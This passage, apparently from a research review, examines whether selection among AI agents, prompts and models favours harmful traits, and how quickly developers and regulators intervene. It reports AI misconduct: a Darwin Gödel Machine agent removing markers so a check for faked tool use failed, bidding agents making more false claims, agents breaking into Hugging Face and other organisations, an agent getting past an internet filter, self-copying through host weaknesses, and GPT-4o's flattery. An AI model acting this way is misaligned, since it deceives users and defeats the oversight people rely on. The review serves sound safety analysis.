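Averaged over ten runs, accuracy in the market with fines rose from 37 to 94 per cent. In the market that charged for tokens, the average answer shrank from 309 tokens to 160, and accuracy fell from 37 to 10 per cent. Models do arithmetic better when they write out their working, but the charge for tokens selected against doing so. One surviving prompt began "You are a silent calculator". The loss of accuracy was a side effect of selection for shorter answers, as the loss of starch was in the Illinois maize.

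In the random-survival control, Pilgrim and colleagues removed two random agents per round and copied random parents, yet accuracy still rose from 38 to 67 per cent. Chance could explain this rise, but Claude may also tend to make prompts more elaborate whenever it rewrites them. Without the control, a reader would probably credit selection with the entire rise to 94 per cent in the market with fines.

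The token market provides the clearest evidence of selection. It replaced agents at the same rate as the control but finished 57 percentage points less accurate, so selection must have outweighed any tendency to elaborate. The market with fines finished 27 points more accurate than the control. Selection probably added more than 27 points there, because that market replaced fewer than half as many agents as the control, so rewriting had fewer chances to raise accuracy.

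These 25 rounds amounted to far fewer than 25 generations. The market with fines replaced about 19 agents per run, slightly less than one full turnover, and the token market turned over two and a half times. Change came quickly because the penalties were severe. An agent that always answered wrongly lost 400 units a round and went bankrupt in the third round, while one that always answered correctly could stay indefinitely.

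Chance also removed many lineages. In the control, an average of 6.7 of the 20 founders still had descendants at the end, compared with 1.3 in the token market.

### Cooperation and deception in other games

Other experiments have tested whether selection favours selfish or dishonest agents, and the results vary by game and model. *An evolutionary model of personality traits related to cooperative behavior* (Suzuki, 2023) used written descriptions of personality as genes. The agents played the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which each player gains by betraying the other, but both do better if neither betrays than if both do. Cooperative and selfish personalities each spread through the population repeatedly, but neither prevailed permanently.

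In *Will Systems of LLM Agents Cooperate* (2025), language models wrote aggressive, cooperative and neutral strategies, and a simulation replaced players one at a time with copies of players chosen according to their scores. In an illustrative run that began with eight aggressive players and two cooperative ones, the whole population was aggressive after 29 replacements, fewer than three full turnovers. Drift alone would probably have given the same result, because most players were aggressive at the start.

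*Evolutionary Dynamics of Cooperation in Next-Generation LLM Agent Systems* (2026), a successor study with newer models, measured the gap in payoff between aggressive and cooperative strategies. The gap ranged from 0.454 to 0.925 on the paper's index, depending on the model and the prompt, so the strength of selection in the same game can differ about twofold.

Payoffs can also determine the result almost completely. In *Evolution of Cooperation in LLM-Agent Societies* (2025), agents imitated strategies with higher payoffs over ten rounds of a game about sharing a restaurant bill. When punishment became harsher, the whole population switched to one cooperative strategy. The language model followed its assigned strategies perfectly, and the result matched that of an older mathematical model without language models.

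Selection does not always favour deception. *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (2025) used game payoffs to calculate which types of Kimi-K2 agent would spread. In one game, agents that simply maximised their payoff dominated, even though one of the competing types was deceptive.

*Evolving Deception* (Ying, Dai and colleagues, 2026) reports a more worrying result from agents based on GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and four other models. The agents bid for contracts from a client who could not see their true abilities. After each session, an agent reviewed what had happened and rewrote its instructions. Where the rules allowed deception, the agent based on Qwen3-Max raised its win rate from 12 to 56 per cent after a single rewrite and made more false claims.

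This is directed change, because the experiment neither copied nor discarded any agents. Ying and colleagues call deception an "evolutionarily stable strategy", but they would need to show that honest bidders could not invade a population of deceivers. Even before any rewriting, and without permission to deceive, the models made at least one false claim in 84 to 94 per cent of single-round bids. To test whether competition causes the increase in deception, researchers could give some agents shuffled results to learn from. If those agents' deception rose just as much, rewriting alone would be responsible.

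### The Darwin Gödel Machine

Some systems combine deliberate rewriting with selection. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) starts with one programming agent based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. In each round, the system picks a parent from an archive, favouring agents with high scores and few offspring. The parent reads logs of its own attempts at test problems, proposes an improvement and edits a copy of its code, leaving the underlying model unchanged. The new agent joins the archive if it can still edit code, even if it scores badly.

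Over 80 rounds, the best score on SWE-bench, a test of fixing bugs in real software, rose from 20 to 50 per cent. About 51 per cent of the new agents qualified for the archive, which implies that it ended with 42 agents, including the original. The run took about two weeks with two rounds in progress at once, so each round lasted roughly eight hours.

On Polyglot, a test in several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2 to 30.7 per cent. The best agent had scored 38 per cent on the smaller set of problems used during the search, so part of its apparent gain there was probably luck.

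In a separate run of 150 rounds, Zhang and colleagues tried to stop agents from faking tool use, such as inventing the output of a program they had never run. The software recorded real tool use with special markers. A hidden check looked for these markers in the model's own text, where they would appear only if the model was faking. One agent got a perfect score by removing the markers, against its instructions, so the check could not detect faking. The best agent that did not cheat scored 1.67 out of 2.

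The cheating agent was two modifications away from the original, fewer than the four to six generations that Lo and Zhao calculated for directed search. But it was numbered 114 in the archive, so the system had probably tried about a hundred other variants first. Two generations were enough because a capable programmer can disable a check in one edit, so the trick did not have to build up through selection of small accidental changes. Selection would still have favoured the result.

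Zhang and colleagues ran three useful comparisons on SWE-bench:

- When the system always edited its latest working version, regardless of score, it reached 23 per cent.
- When it always built on the highest-scoring agent, it reached 39.7 per cent.
- When it kept the archive but the original agent made every edit, it reached 39 per cent.

The first result suggests that 80 rounds of rewriting achieve little without selection. But that version also had no archive, so a bad edit could spoil everything after it. A cleaner control would keep the archive and pick parents at random.

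Related studies of program search disagree about how much it helps to favour high-scoring programs as parents for new ones. In *ShinkaEvolve* (2025), favouring them beat random search at packing circles. *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution* (2026) tested two methods that do not favour high-scoring parents, and found that such methods can compete with much more elaborate evolutionary systems. One method generates many independent programs and keeps the best at the end, and the other shows the model a random selection of earlier programs that ran.

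According to the survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), the Huxley-Gödel Machine, a later self-modifying system, judges an agent partly by its descendants' results. This should help it avoid discarding good ancestors of the kind Harris describes. Live-SWE-Agent, another later self-modifying system, alters its own tools during a job, which makes changes much more frequent but does not by itself add generations of selection.

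### Language models that reproduce

In all these experiments, outside software does the copying. In *Self-Replicating Language Models*, Hintze (2026) built tiny models that reproduce themselves. Each model memorises a program and writes it out when prompted. Running the program trains a new model on the same text. Mistakes in writing out the program are the mutations. Claude Opus 5.5 wrote the first program, but the later changes were accidental.

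One population contained 100 such models, each allotted the same amount of computing. Whatever a model didn't use for its own training went to producing offspring, and 100 models drawn at random from all the offspring formed the next generation. The original model copied itself exactly only 5.5 per cent of the time. After 16 generations, the survivors did so 92 per cent of the time, mainly because of two mutations. A model with the first mutation produced about nine times as many exact copies as the original. With an advantage that large, the spread formula gives about four generations for a mutation to go from 1 per cent of a population to 99 per cent. Since the mutations were blind, selection is the only plausible explanation for the increase in exact copying.

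A badly chosen selection rule can do damage just as quickly. In an earlier run, Hintze favoured parents only for using little computing power to reproduce. One mutant saved computing power by barely training, and in generation 17 it took 99 of the 100 parent places. Its offspring could not reproduce, so the population died out in the next generation.

Another experiment ran for many more generations but produced only a modest improvement. Hintze evolved 100 populations from each of four starting models for up to 5,000 generations. The models copied their own weights with small random changes, and selection favoured those that were better at catching falling blocks. Average success among working models rose from 50 per cent to only 57–60 per cent, because most mutations that had any effect damaged the copying program. In 12 populations, a mutation disabled the line of code that produced mutations,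 so evolution stopped.

By contrast, a lineage that varied almost entirely in its block-catching instructions became perfect in 107 steps, or 75 minutes. A similar search with no language model improved about as fast, so the speed came from selecting among useful variations rather than from the model's intelligence.

Traits that were not under selection decayed. One lineage carried 100 facts that had no effect on its success. After 300 steps, 26 of the facts contained errors, and the model could answer only 84 of the questions about them. A safety disposition that doesn't help an agent spread could fade in the same way if copying is inaccurate.

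Reproduction by training takes much longer with useful models. Hintze had Qwen3-0.6B, one of the smallest pretrained language models, train a newly initialised copy of itself. This took about two days on a powerful chip, and the copy recovered only about a third of its parent's advantage over guessing. At that pace, 16 generations would take about a month, even if each generation trained all its copies in parallel.

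### The experiments compared

| Experiment | Population and rounds | What passes on | Selection rule | Change | Main cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vallinder and Hughes | 12 agents, 10 generations | Written strategies | Richest half survives | Donations rise with Claude and fall with GPT-4o | Unclear |
| Pilgrim and colleagues, fines | 20 agents, 25 rounds | System prompts | Bankrupt agents leave; the most profitable supply copies | Accuracy rises from 37% to 94% | Selection, perhaps helped by rewriting |
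| Pilgrim and colleagues, token charge | 20 agents, 25 rounds | System prompts | The same | Accuracy falls from 37% to 10% | Selection |
| Ying and colleagues | Pairs of bidders, 1 rewrite | An agent's own instructions | None | More wins and more false claims | Deliberate rewriting |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | Archive grows from 1 to about 42 agents, 80 rounds | Agent code | High scorers with few offspring are likelier parents | SWE-bench score rises from 20% to 50% | Rewriting and selection together |
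| Hintze | 100 tiny models, 16 generations | A program that trains the next model | Working, cheap copies leave more offspring | Exact copying rises from 5.5% to 92% | Selection |

### From laboratory rounds to the market

A shift within ten laboratory rounds does not show that the market would produce the same shift in ten rounds. The breeder's equation illustrates the difference. Suppose an experimenter keeps the top half of a large population, the disposition alone decides which agents those are, and copies inherit it completely. The average rises by 0.8 standard deviations per round. If the market also keeps the top half, but the correlation between disposition and success is only 0.2 and heritability is 0.5, the average rises by 0.08 standard deviations. Ten laboratory rounds would correspond to 100 market rounds, or 50 years if each round takes six months.

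That comparison still assumes a constant selection rule. Pilgrim and colleagues charged for the same thing in all 25 rounds, but buyers' preferences change. If customers favoured short answers in six rounds and careful ones in four, with equal strength, the net change would equal only about two rounds of constant selection. The researchers had also used a pilot to set the difficulty of the problems so that accuracy could rise or fall, and other settings might have produced slower change.

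Inheritance is less reliable outside the laboratory because developers replace the underlying model. The agent that the Darwin Gödel Machine produced for SWE-bench kept its advantage when Zhang and colleagues switched it to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scoring 59.5 per cent against the original agent's 19 per cent. But the agent it produced for Polyglot with OpenAI's o3-mini beat the original by only about one percentage point when they ran both on Claude models.

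A model upgrade can change dispositions even more. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) found that GPT-5 Mini betrayed its partners 33 times more often than GPT-4o Mini. Cooperative prompts selected on the older model might not work on the newer one. This problem does not normally arise in laboratory populations, because every agent uses the same model throughout.

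Experiments could resemble the market more closely by mixing agents based on different models and replacing one of the models halfway through. They could also change the payment rule between rounds. Each version could include a control in which agents survive at random.

Real customers also react to the results they see. In the experiment by Pilgrim and colleagues, nobody intervened as accuracy fell to 10 per cent. A business whose calculator got nine answers in ten wrong would soon find out and could quickly rewrite the prompt. Most businesses pay for tokens, so some pressure towards short answers already exists, and Pilgrim and colleagues think it could lower accuracy where nobody checks the work.

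## How quickly people have steered, paused or regulated AI systems

Pilgrim and colleagues let their calculators get worse for 25 rounds, but outside a laboratory people usually intervene. Developers retrain models, withdraw them or stop training them, and governments restrict what developers may do. These interventions can change which versions people copy, and can also end the process before selection has had enough rounds to matter. Scholars have mostly debated the first effect, but the dates of past interventions give some idea of how soon the second could happen.

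### The domestication argument

In *The Selfish Machine?*, the philosophers Boudry and Friederich argue that human direction makes AI development a poor example of natural selection. They accept that AI systems can meet Lewontin's conditions, but they regard those conditions as a bare minimum that a process can meet without resembling the evolution of wild animals.

They borrow a framework from Godfrey-Smith, who places evolving populations in a "Darwinian space". Each dimension is a respect in which a population can be more or less Darwinian. The dimensions include how accurately its members are copied, whether small changes in a trait produce small changes in fitness, and how much an individual's success depends on its own features rather than luck. Wild animals score highly on all of these. Marginal cases include an empire that outgrows its neighbours without producing offspring and a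 computer virus that spreads without mutating.

On this view, AI development is also some way from the standard case of selection. Companies borrow from one another, so a model's lineage includes its rivals as well as its predecessor. Engineers often replace whole components instead of making small changes. They also partly understand what they are building, and can direct the process both when they decide what to change and when they decide which version to keep. Boudry and Friederich think the choice of which version to keep matters more, since even random changes can serve human purposes if people choose among the results.

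Boudry and Friederich's main analogy is domestication, which they define as human control over reproduction. Dog breeders have long favoured obedience and low aggression, and owners often kill aggressive dogs or stop them from breeding. Lewontin's conditions hold for dogs as well as wolves, but selection has made dogs meeker. Boudry and Friederich accuse Hendrycks of switching between two meanings of natural selection. He starts from the minimal meaning, which includes breeding, and then predicts selfish AIs, a conclusion they think follows only if selection is blind.

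They don't claim that domesticated means safe. Some breeders want vicious dogs, and an army that kept only its deadliest AI systems would also be domesticating them.

Domestication, as they use the term, covers both selection and directed change. A fox breeder who keeps the tamest pups needs several generations, but an engineer can retrain a model that flatters users without waiting for a new one. So the argument is mostly about the direction of selection. It gives no reason to expect fewer rounds of selection, and it holds only to the extent that people can see what they are choosing.

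An AI that understood how people choose might hide its selfishness. Boudry and Friederich reply that such an AI would have to be selfish already, so selection would not have made it selfish. For selection to do that, each generation would have to be slightly more selfish than the last without its designers noticing and selecting against the trait, and Boudry and Friederich know of no convincing reason to expect this. Their reply is persuasive about selfishness that builds up gradually, but less so about a disposition that a model picks up from its training text, because that could be present from the first generation. In Lo and Zhao's example, honest AIs needed hundreds of generations to displace ones that only pretended to comply.

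Boudry and Friederich also argue that people can guide the selection of AI models without understanding how the models work. Breeders produced useful crops for thousands of years without knowing about DNA, although potatoes sometimes turned poisonous when a dormant gene became active again.

They point out that flying became safer while airlines competed for customers. Passengers cared about crashes, regulators set standards, and the security failures behind the 1988 Lockerbie bombing helped to bankrupt Pan Am. But a crash is hard for passengers to overlook, whereas a student whose tutor flatters her may never notice the harm and may recommend the tutor to her friends.

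Boudry and Friederich do agree with Hendrycks that AIs would have "gone feral", like domestic animals that escape and breed on their own, if they copied themselves without human supervision and competed for money and computing power. They think many generations of such competition, given some source of variation, could produce AIs that seek power and resist being switched off. They add that highly intelligent AIs might instead plan their own evolution, which would be no more blind than selective breeding.

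### Breeder and ecosystem scenarios

In the abstract of their April 2026 *PNAS* paper, reprinted by The Living Library, evolutionary biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and AI researcher Luc Steels distinguish "breeder" from "ecosystem" scenarios. In breeder scenarios, people set the criteria for success and control reproduction. In ecosystem scenarios, selection arises from an open environment and human control erodes.

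Tierra, a digital world that the biologist Tom Ray built more than 30 years ago, is a small, safely enclosed ecosystem. Its programs copied themselves and competed for memory and processor time, and Ray set no goals for them. According to The Brighter Side of News' *Evolvable AI could push technology into a new phase of evolution*, parasites evolved that skipped the resource-intensive copying steps and used their neighbours' code. Hosts then evolved resistance, and new parasites exploited the old ones.

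Müller, Steels and Szathmáry expect AI to evolve faster than organisms. An AI can pass on what it has learned, and it can improve by design instead of relying on random mutation. Developers can also merge models or move a trained add-on from one to another, much as bacteria exchange genes. Steels calls the potential speed "deeply alarming" in *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, an announcement from Szathmáry's institute, the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research.

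These mechanisms probably save generations, as inherited learning and directed search did in Lo and Zhao's simulations. But neither the announcement nor the news account gives the length of a generation. Most of the saving comes from directed change, and the people trying to correct a model can use the same methods.

Their main objection to the domestication analogy is that breeders and AI developers select for different traits. A cow that gives more milk is no harder to fence in. Developers select AIs for cognitive ability, the trait that keeps people in charge of cows, so each successful round of selection may weaken people's control over AIs.

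Boudry answered them in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, a version of which Quillette published on 19 May 2026 as *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral*. He argues that chess programs became far stronger than any grandmaster without becoming harder to control. That is true, but a chess program can only choose moves, while the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July could write code and use the internet. The incident weakens the comparison with chess, but it doesn't show that evolution is under way, because selection had not bred the agents to break in.

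Müller, Steels and Szathmáry also pointed out that control is decentralised. Anyone can copy and modify an open model, and downstream platforms may select for engagement or for getting past filters. Boudry compares this to the breeding of dogs and crops, which thousands of breeders shaped without a central plan. With so many tastes involved, he argues, AIs are less likely to converge on one selfish type. His argument depends on those tastes differing, as they did between shepherds and hunters. If most customers enjoy flattery, independent businesses will all push their AI tutors towards it.

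His stronger argument is that the Darwin Gödel Machine is an example of breeding, because its human designers chose the programming tests that determined which agents became parents. Müller and his co-authors see it as a step towards an ecosystem.

#### Does control have to be perfect?

Antibiotics favour resistant bacteria by killing the others. By analogy, the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research warns that any imperfect control will select most strongly for AIs that can escape it, and says that human control over AI reproduction must be complete. Boudry accepts the mechanism but expects a long contest like the one between computer viruses and antivirus software, with neither side winning permanently.

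A simple calculation suggests that control can be imperfect and still succeed. Suppose a million escaped programs each make three copies per round and then expire. Defenders delete 90 per cent of the ordinary copies, but only 80 per cent of the copies of a stealthier variant that starts as 1 per cent of the population. On average, an ordinary program leaves 0.3 surviving copies and a stealthy one leaves 0.6. After 13 rounds, the stealthy variant makes up about 99 per cent of the population, but only about 13 of its programs remain.

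If each program made six copies, the stealthy variant would grow by 20 per cent a round. The defenders therefore have to delete copies faster than the stealthiest variant can make them. They also have to finish before a stealthier one appears, which is harder if the programs can redesign themselves.

#### Thousands of generations or millions?

*PNAS* published a short letter from Boudry and a reply in July. In *Reply to Boudry*, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) argue that the possible collapse of society justifies acting before the evidence is complete. They repeat that people can test only how an AI behaves, and so may miss rare but catastrophic faults. They also cite experiments in which AI systems copied themselves without explicit prompting, or without permission by exploiting weaknesses in the host computer. They acknowledge that this ability did not come from evolution, but say it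 could allow evolution to start.

Boudry, in *What Does AI Want?*, objects that precaution can also do harm, as when lives were lost because governments suspended a useful COVID vaccine. He still supports banning the release of self-replicating agents. He disagrees mainly about how far off the danger is, and his figures for how much selection it would take vary. In May he wrote that a desire for dominance would have to be programmed or arise from thousands of generations of blind selection. In the later essay he mentions millions of rounds. At one round a day, a thousand rounds take under three years and a million take about 2,700.

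Boudry gives no derivation for either figure, and both may be too high for tendencies that models already have. He says that language models produce deceptive text because they learned from text written by people, and he regards this as imitation with no selfish goal behind it. Even so, because the behaviour already exists, selection could make it more common, which took the fox breeders and maize growers about ten generations.

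### GPT-4o and the flattery update

The sycophantic GPT-4o update of April 2025 is the best-documented case of people approving a harmful trait and a developer then removing it. It flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fed their anger and encouraged impulsive acts. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the update passed the company's checks.

OpenAI had released five major updates to GPT-4o since May 2024, or roughly one every ten weeks, all aimed at personality and helpfulness. The count of flagship releases excludes these updates. For each update, engineers try many small adjustments separately and combine the promising ones in a single model. They then train that model with reinforcement learning, in which it writes answers, several reward signals score them, and high-scoring answers become more likely.

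This time the engineers added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI believes that this and other changes, each of which had looked beneficial by itself, together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

The finished model did well on OpenAI's standard tests, none of which measured sycophancy. OpenAI then gave the new version to a small group of users in an A/B test and compared their ratings, preferences and usage with those for the old version. The users seemed to like the new version. Some expert testers felt its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI launched it because of the users' response.

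OpenAI began rolling out the GPT‑4o update on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. Late on Sunday it changed the system prompt to reduce the flattery, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version. The Decoder (2025) reports that free users had the old version back by Tuesday 29 April and that paying users were to get it later that day. The episode lasted about five days, during which the update could have reached a large part of the 500 million people who, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, used ChatGPT every week.

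The table separates selection from directed change at each step.

| Step | What changed | Kind of change |
|---|---|---|
| Trying adjustments separately | Engineers keep those that look beneficial | Selection among adjustments |
| Training on users' clicks | One model learns to please users more | Directed change with an unwanted side effect |
| A/B test and launch | The new version replaces the old one | Selection between two variants |
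| New system prompt on Sunday | The same model flatters less | Directed change |
| Rollback | OpenAI discards the new version | Selection by the developer, in the opposite direction |

Training produced most of the extra flattery in a single update. Reinforcement learning favours some answers over others, but the answers don't compete as versions of the model. The flattering version then passed selection, but the choice between two finished versions supplied at most one bit of information, far too little to build such a disposition from nothing.

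That contribution still supports part of Hendrycks's argument, because users favoured the more flattering variant and their approval outweighed the doubts of the people responsible for spotting such problems. OpenAI has not published how strongly users preferred it, so the strength of selection is unknown.

OpenAI promised to change its criteria as well as the model. It said it would test for sycophancy before each launch, block launches over bad behaviour even when user ratings were good, and give more weight to long-term satisfaction. If it has kept these promises, these changes should stop a similar version before it reaches users.

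#### Users who wanted GPT-4o back

The rollback removed only the latest increase in flattery. Users still knew GPT-4o for its people-pleasing manner, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026). OpenAI withdrew the model from ChatGPT in August 2025, when GPT-5 came out, and brought it back for paying subscribers after they protested. OpenAI (2026) said some had wanted more time to move their work to another model. Others were attached to GPT-4o itself. One user quoted by Fortune (2026) wrote that every model can say "I love you" but only GPT-4o had made them feel it.

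OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026, saying that only 0.1 per cent of users still chose it each day. Fortune estimated that this was about 100,000 people, assuming 100 million daily users. The true number may well be higher, given how many people used ChatGPT each week in 2025.

OpenAI had restored GPT-4o only for paying subscribers, and most people use whatever model a product gives them, so the small percentage doesn't show that few people liked it. OpenAI's choice of default probably had more effect on GPT-4o's survival than users' preferences did.

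Some of GPT-4o's manner survived in later models. According to Fortune, OpenAI said that it had considered users' fondness for GPT-4o's warmth when it developed GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, and it let people choose a tone for the newer models. It also added safeguards that discourage the kind of relationship some users had formed with GPT-4o. The old model could therefore influence its successors without supplying their weights, because OpenAI directed the changes partly in response to complaints from users who liked it.

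OpenAI has retired ChatGPT models quickly since then. Its *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models* lists GPT-5.1 as retired on 11 March 2026, about four months after its release. Both models remained available to developers after ChatGPT users lost access.

### The training pauses of 2026

Rolling back a model requires an earlier version that people trust. When the fault may lie in how a company trains its models, the company has to pause some of the training while it investigates, as OpenAI and Anthropic both did in 2026.

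OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and OpenAI concluded four days later that its own agents were probably responsible, according to its technical report. Axios reported that OpenAI said on 18 August that it had put a two-week pause on reinforcement learning meant for deployment. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* adds that the company's largest planned run of that kind stayed on hold until 28 August.

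At the end of July, Anadolu Agency reported that Claude models had broken into three real organisations during misconfigured security tests dating back to April. On 31 August, Anthropic said in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* that it had halted external cyber evaluations and paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks. If these measures were a response to the break-ins, they came as much as five months after the first one.

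A third case was much faster. According to the Press Trust of India, an OpenAI agent in training got past a filter on its internet access on 20 September and put questions to an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped that training run, and by 25 September it had said it would pause all other training, testing and operation of its most capable models that involved tools. The Associated Press instead linked the pause to incidents over the summer in which agents had probed US government websites. On that account, the response took weeks or months instead of five days.

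These delays depended largely on how soon someone noticed the problem. Millions of users could see the flattery within a weekend, but the break-ins were harder to notice because they happened during tests in which people expected the models to attack something. A disposition that causes no visible incident could spread for much longer before anyone responds.

### Laws

Legislation is slower still. The European Commission proposed the EU's AI Act on 21 April 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT was released, and lawmakers added rules for general-purpose models during the negotiations. Those rules began to apply in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026, more than five years after the proposal. *The National Law Review* reported in July 2026 that the EU had postponed its requirements for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028. In the United States,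 Illinois will require audits from 2028.

A law takes years to pass, but it can then apply to every later release without a new decision each time. It may also affect companies before it is enforced, since they prepare for rules they expect. The time from proposal to enforcement therefore overstates how long the Act had no influence on developers.

What a law measures also matters. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, point out that existing rules look mainly at a model's capabilities and intended use. They want regulators to ask whether the system around the model can evolve, and propose assessing five things:

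- whether it can start new copies by itself;
- whether its prompts, memories, add-ons or code persist;
- whether anything rewrites or recombines them;
- whether rewards, markets or survival favour some versions;
- whether it can reach outside resources, such as cloud computers.

They would also make developers of high-impact systems keep lineage records and issue agents in signed versions that the developer can revoke. These measures could make it much faster to intervene on agents. OpenAI could replace GPT-4o for everyone because the weights were on its own servers, but nobody can recall a popular skill file or an open model from every computer that has a copy. Lineage records would also supply the generation counts that are now missing.

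### The delays in releases and rounds

The next table converts each delay into flagship releases and into weekly and daily agent-level rounds. A weekly round might be businesses comparing system prompts, and a daily round might be agents reading shared notes from the day before. For Illinois and for delays under six months, the number of releases is the delay divided by the developer's typical gap between flagships. The other two release figures are counts of OpenAI's actual releases.

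| Intervention | Period | Time | Flagship releases | Weekly rounds | Daily rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o update withdrawn | 24 to 29 April 2025 | 5 days | 0.1 | Under 1 | 5 |
| OpenAI's September pause | 20 to 25 September 2026 | 5 days | 0.1 | Under 1 | 5 |
| OpenAI's summer pause | 11 July to 18 August 2026 at the latest | 38 days | 0.7 | 5 | 38 |
| Anthropic's pause | April to 31 August 2026 at the latest | 4 to 5 months | About 3 | 18 to 22 | 123 to 152 |
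| GPT-4o leaves ChatGPT after the rollback | 29 April 2025 to 13 February 2026 | 9½ months | 4 | 41 | 290 |
| Audits begin in Illinois | December 2026 to January 2028 at the earliest | 13 months | About 7 | 57 | 396 |
| EU AI Act, proposal to enforcement | 21 April 2021 to 2 August 2026 | 63 months | 13, from GPT-4 on | 276 | 1,929 |

There was time for this many rounds, but most of them probably never took place. As the earlier evidence showed, nobody knows how often prompts, notes and skill files compete on disposition.

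Suppose a trait starts in 1 per cent of a population and has a 10 per cent advantage per round. If each flagship release were a round, even the 13 releases during the EU's process would raise the trait's share to only 3.4 per cent. With weekly rounds, its share would still be below 2 per cent after OpenAI's 38 days, but would reach about 33 per cent in the time between the GPT-4o rollback and the model's retirement, and 70 per cent before the Illinois audits. With daily rounds, the trait would reach 27 per cent in 38 days and be nearly universal before Anthropic's pause.

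With a twofold advantage, a trait would become nearly universal within 13 releases. Companies have so far intervened within a few releases at most, which leaves little time for selection among flagships. Laws, and company decisions that take several months, are slow enough to leave plenty of time for selection among prompts or skill files, if it is happening.

An intervention also has to reach the level where a disposition is stored, which may be the model's weights or the prompts and files used with it. A training pause stops a developer from producing new weights, but businesses can keep copying prompts and skill files for existing models. Restoring an older model removes a disposition stored in the newer weights but does not change the instructions customers have written.

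### When the people who intervene are also competing

An AI developer who delays a model might lose customers and investors, and then have less influence over the next generation of models. A dog breeder doesn't normally face that risk when rejecting an aggressive puppy. Hendrycks expects this competitive pressure to make developers less cautious, and Anthropic provided an example in February 2026.

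Anthropic had promised to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. A new version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's rules for managing dangerous capabilities, took effect on 24 February without that promise. Semafor reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. The median lead at the frontier has lasted about seven weeks, so that condition could exempt a company from pausing much of the time.

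Anthropic's managers rewrote a policy after looking at the competition. This was not selection among developers, since no cautious company had to fail or shrink for the change to happen. Competition may therefore work faster than the spread formula suggests, because a company can abandon a safety rule when it expects losses, before it suffers any.

Boudry, by contrast, thinks competition encourages alignment, which means making models behave as intended. He cites Will Rinehart's argument that the pressure to release models has also given companies strong reasons to build better alignment tools. Models have scored better on alignment tests over time, and when laboratories find deceptive behaviour they usually retrain against it. But Müller and colleagues' point about rare faults implies that a developer that selects models on such tests may get models that do well on the tests without being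 better aligned.

The pauses from August onwards are better evidence for his side because they were costly. OpenAI and Anthropic both stopped some training while competing closely with each other, and Anthropic did so only six months after weakening its promise. Reuters reported in late September that OpenAI had also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, due in October, after the model failed to stay reliably within its authorised scope in internal tests.

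Still, the companies paused after incidents that had embarrassed them or were likely to, and Anthropic paused only part of its training. The delay to products was also modest. GPT-6.2 Astra came out on 17 November, about 11 weeks after GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's typical gap in 2026 was eight weeks, and the pauses may not explain all of the difference. The pauses show that companies will accept delays of weeks, but not whether they would hold back a profitable model for a year while a rival sold one.

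Delays of that size should not put a cautious developer at much risk of being selected out. Suppose it pauses for four weeks every year and grows 8 per cent less than its rivals as a result. With five developers, population size times the disadvantage is 0.4, so chance would largely decide which of them prospered. If a developer lost half its customers because of a year-long pause, the product would be 2.5, and selection against caution would be strong.
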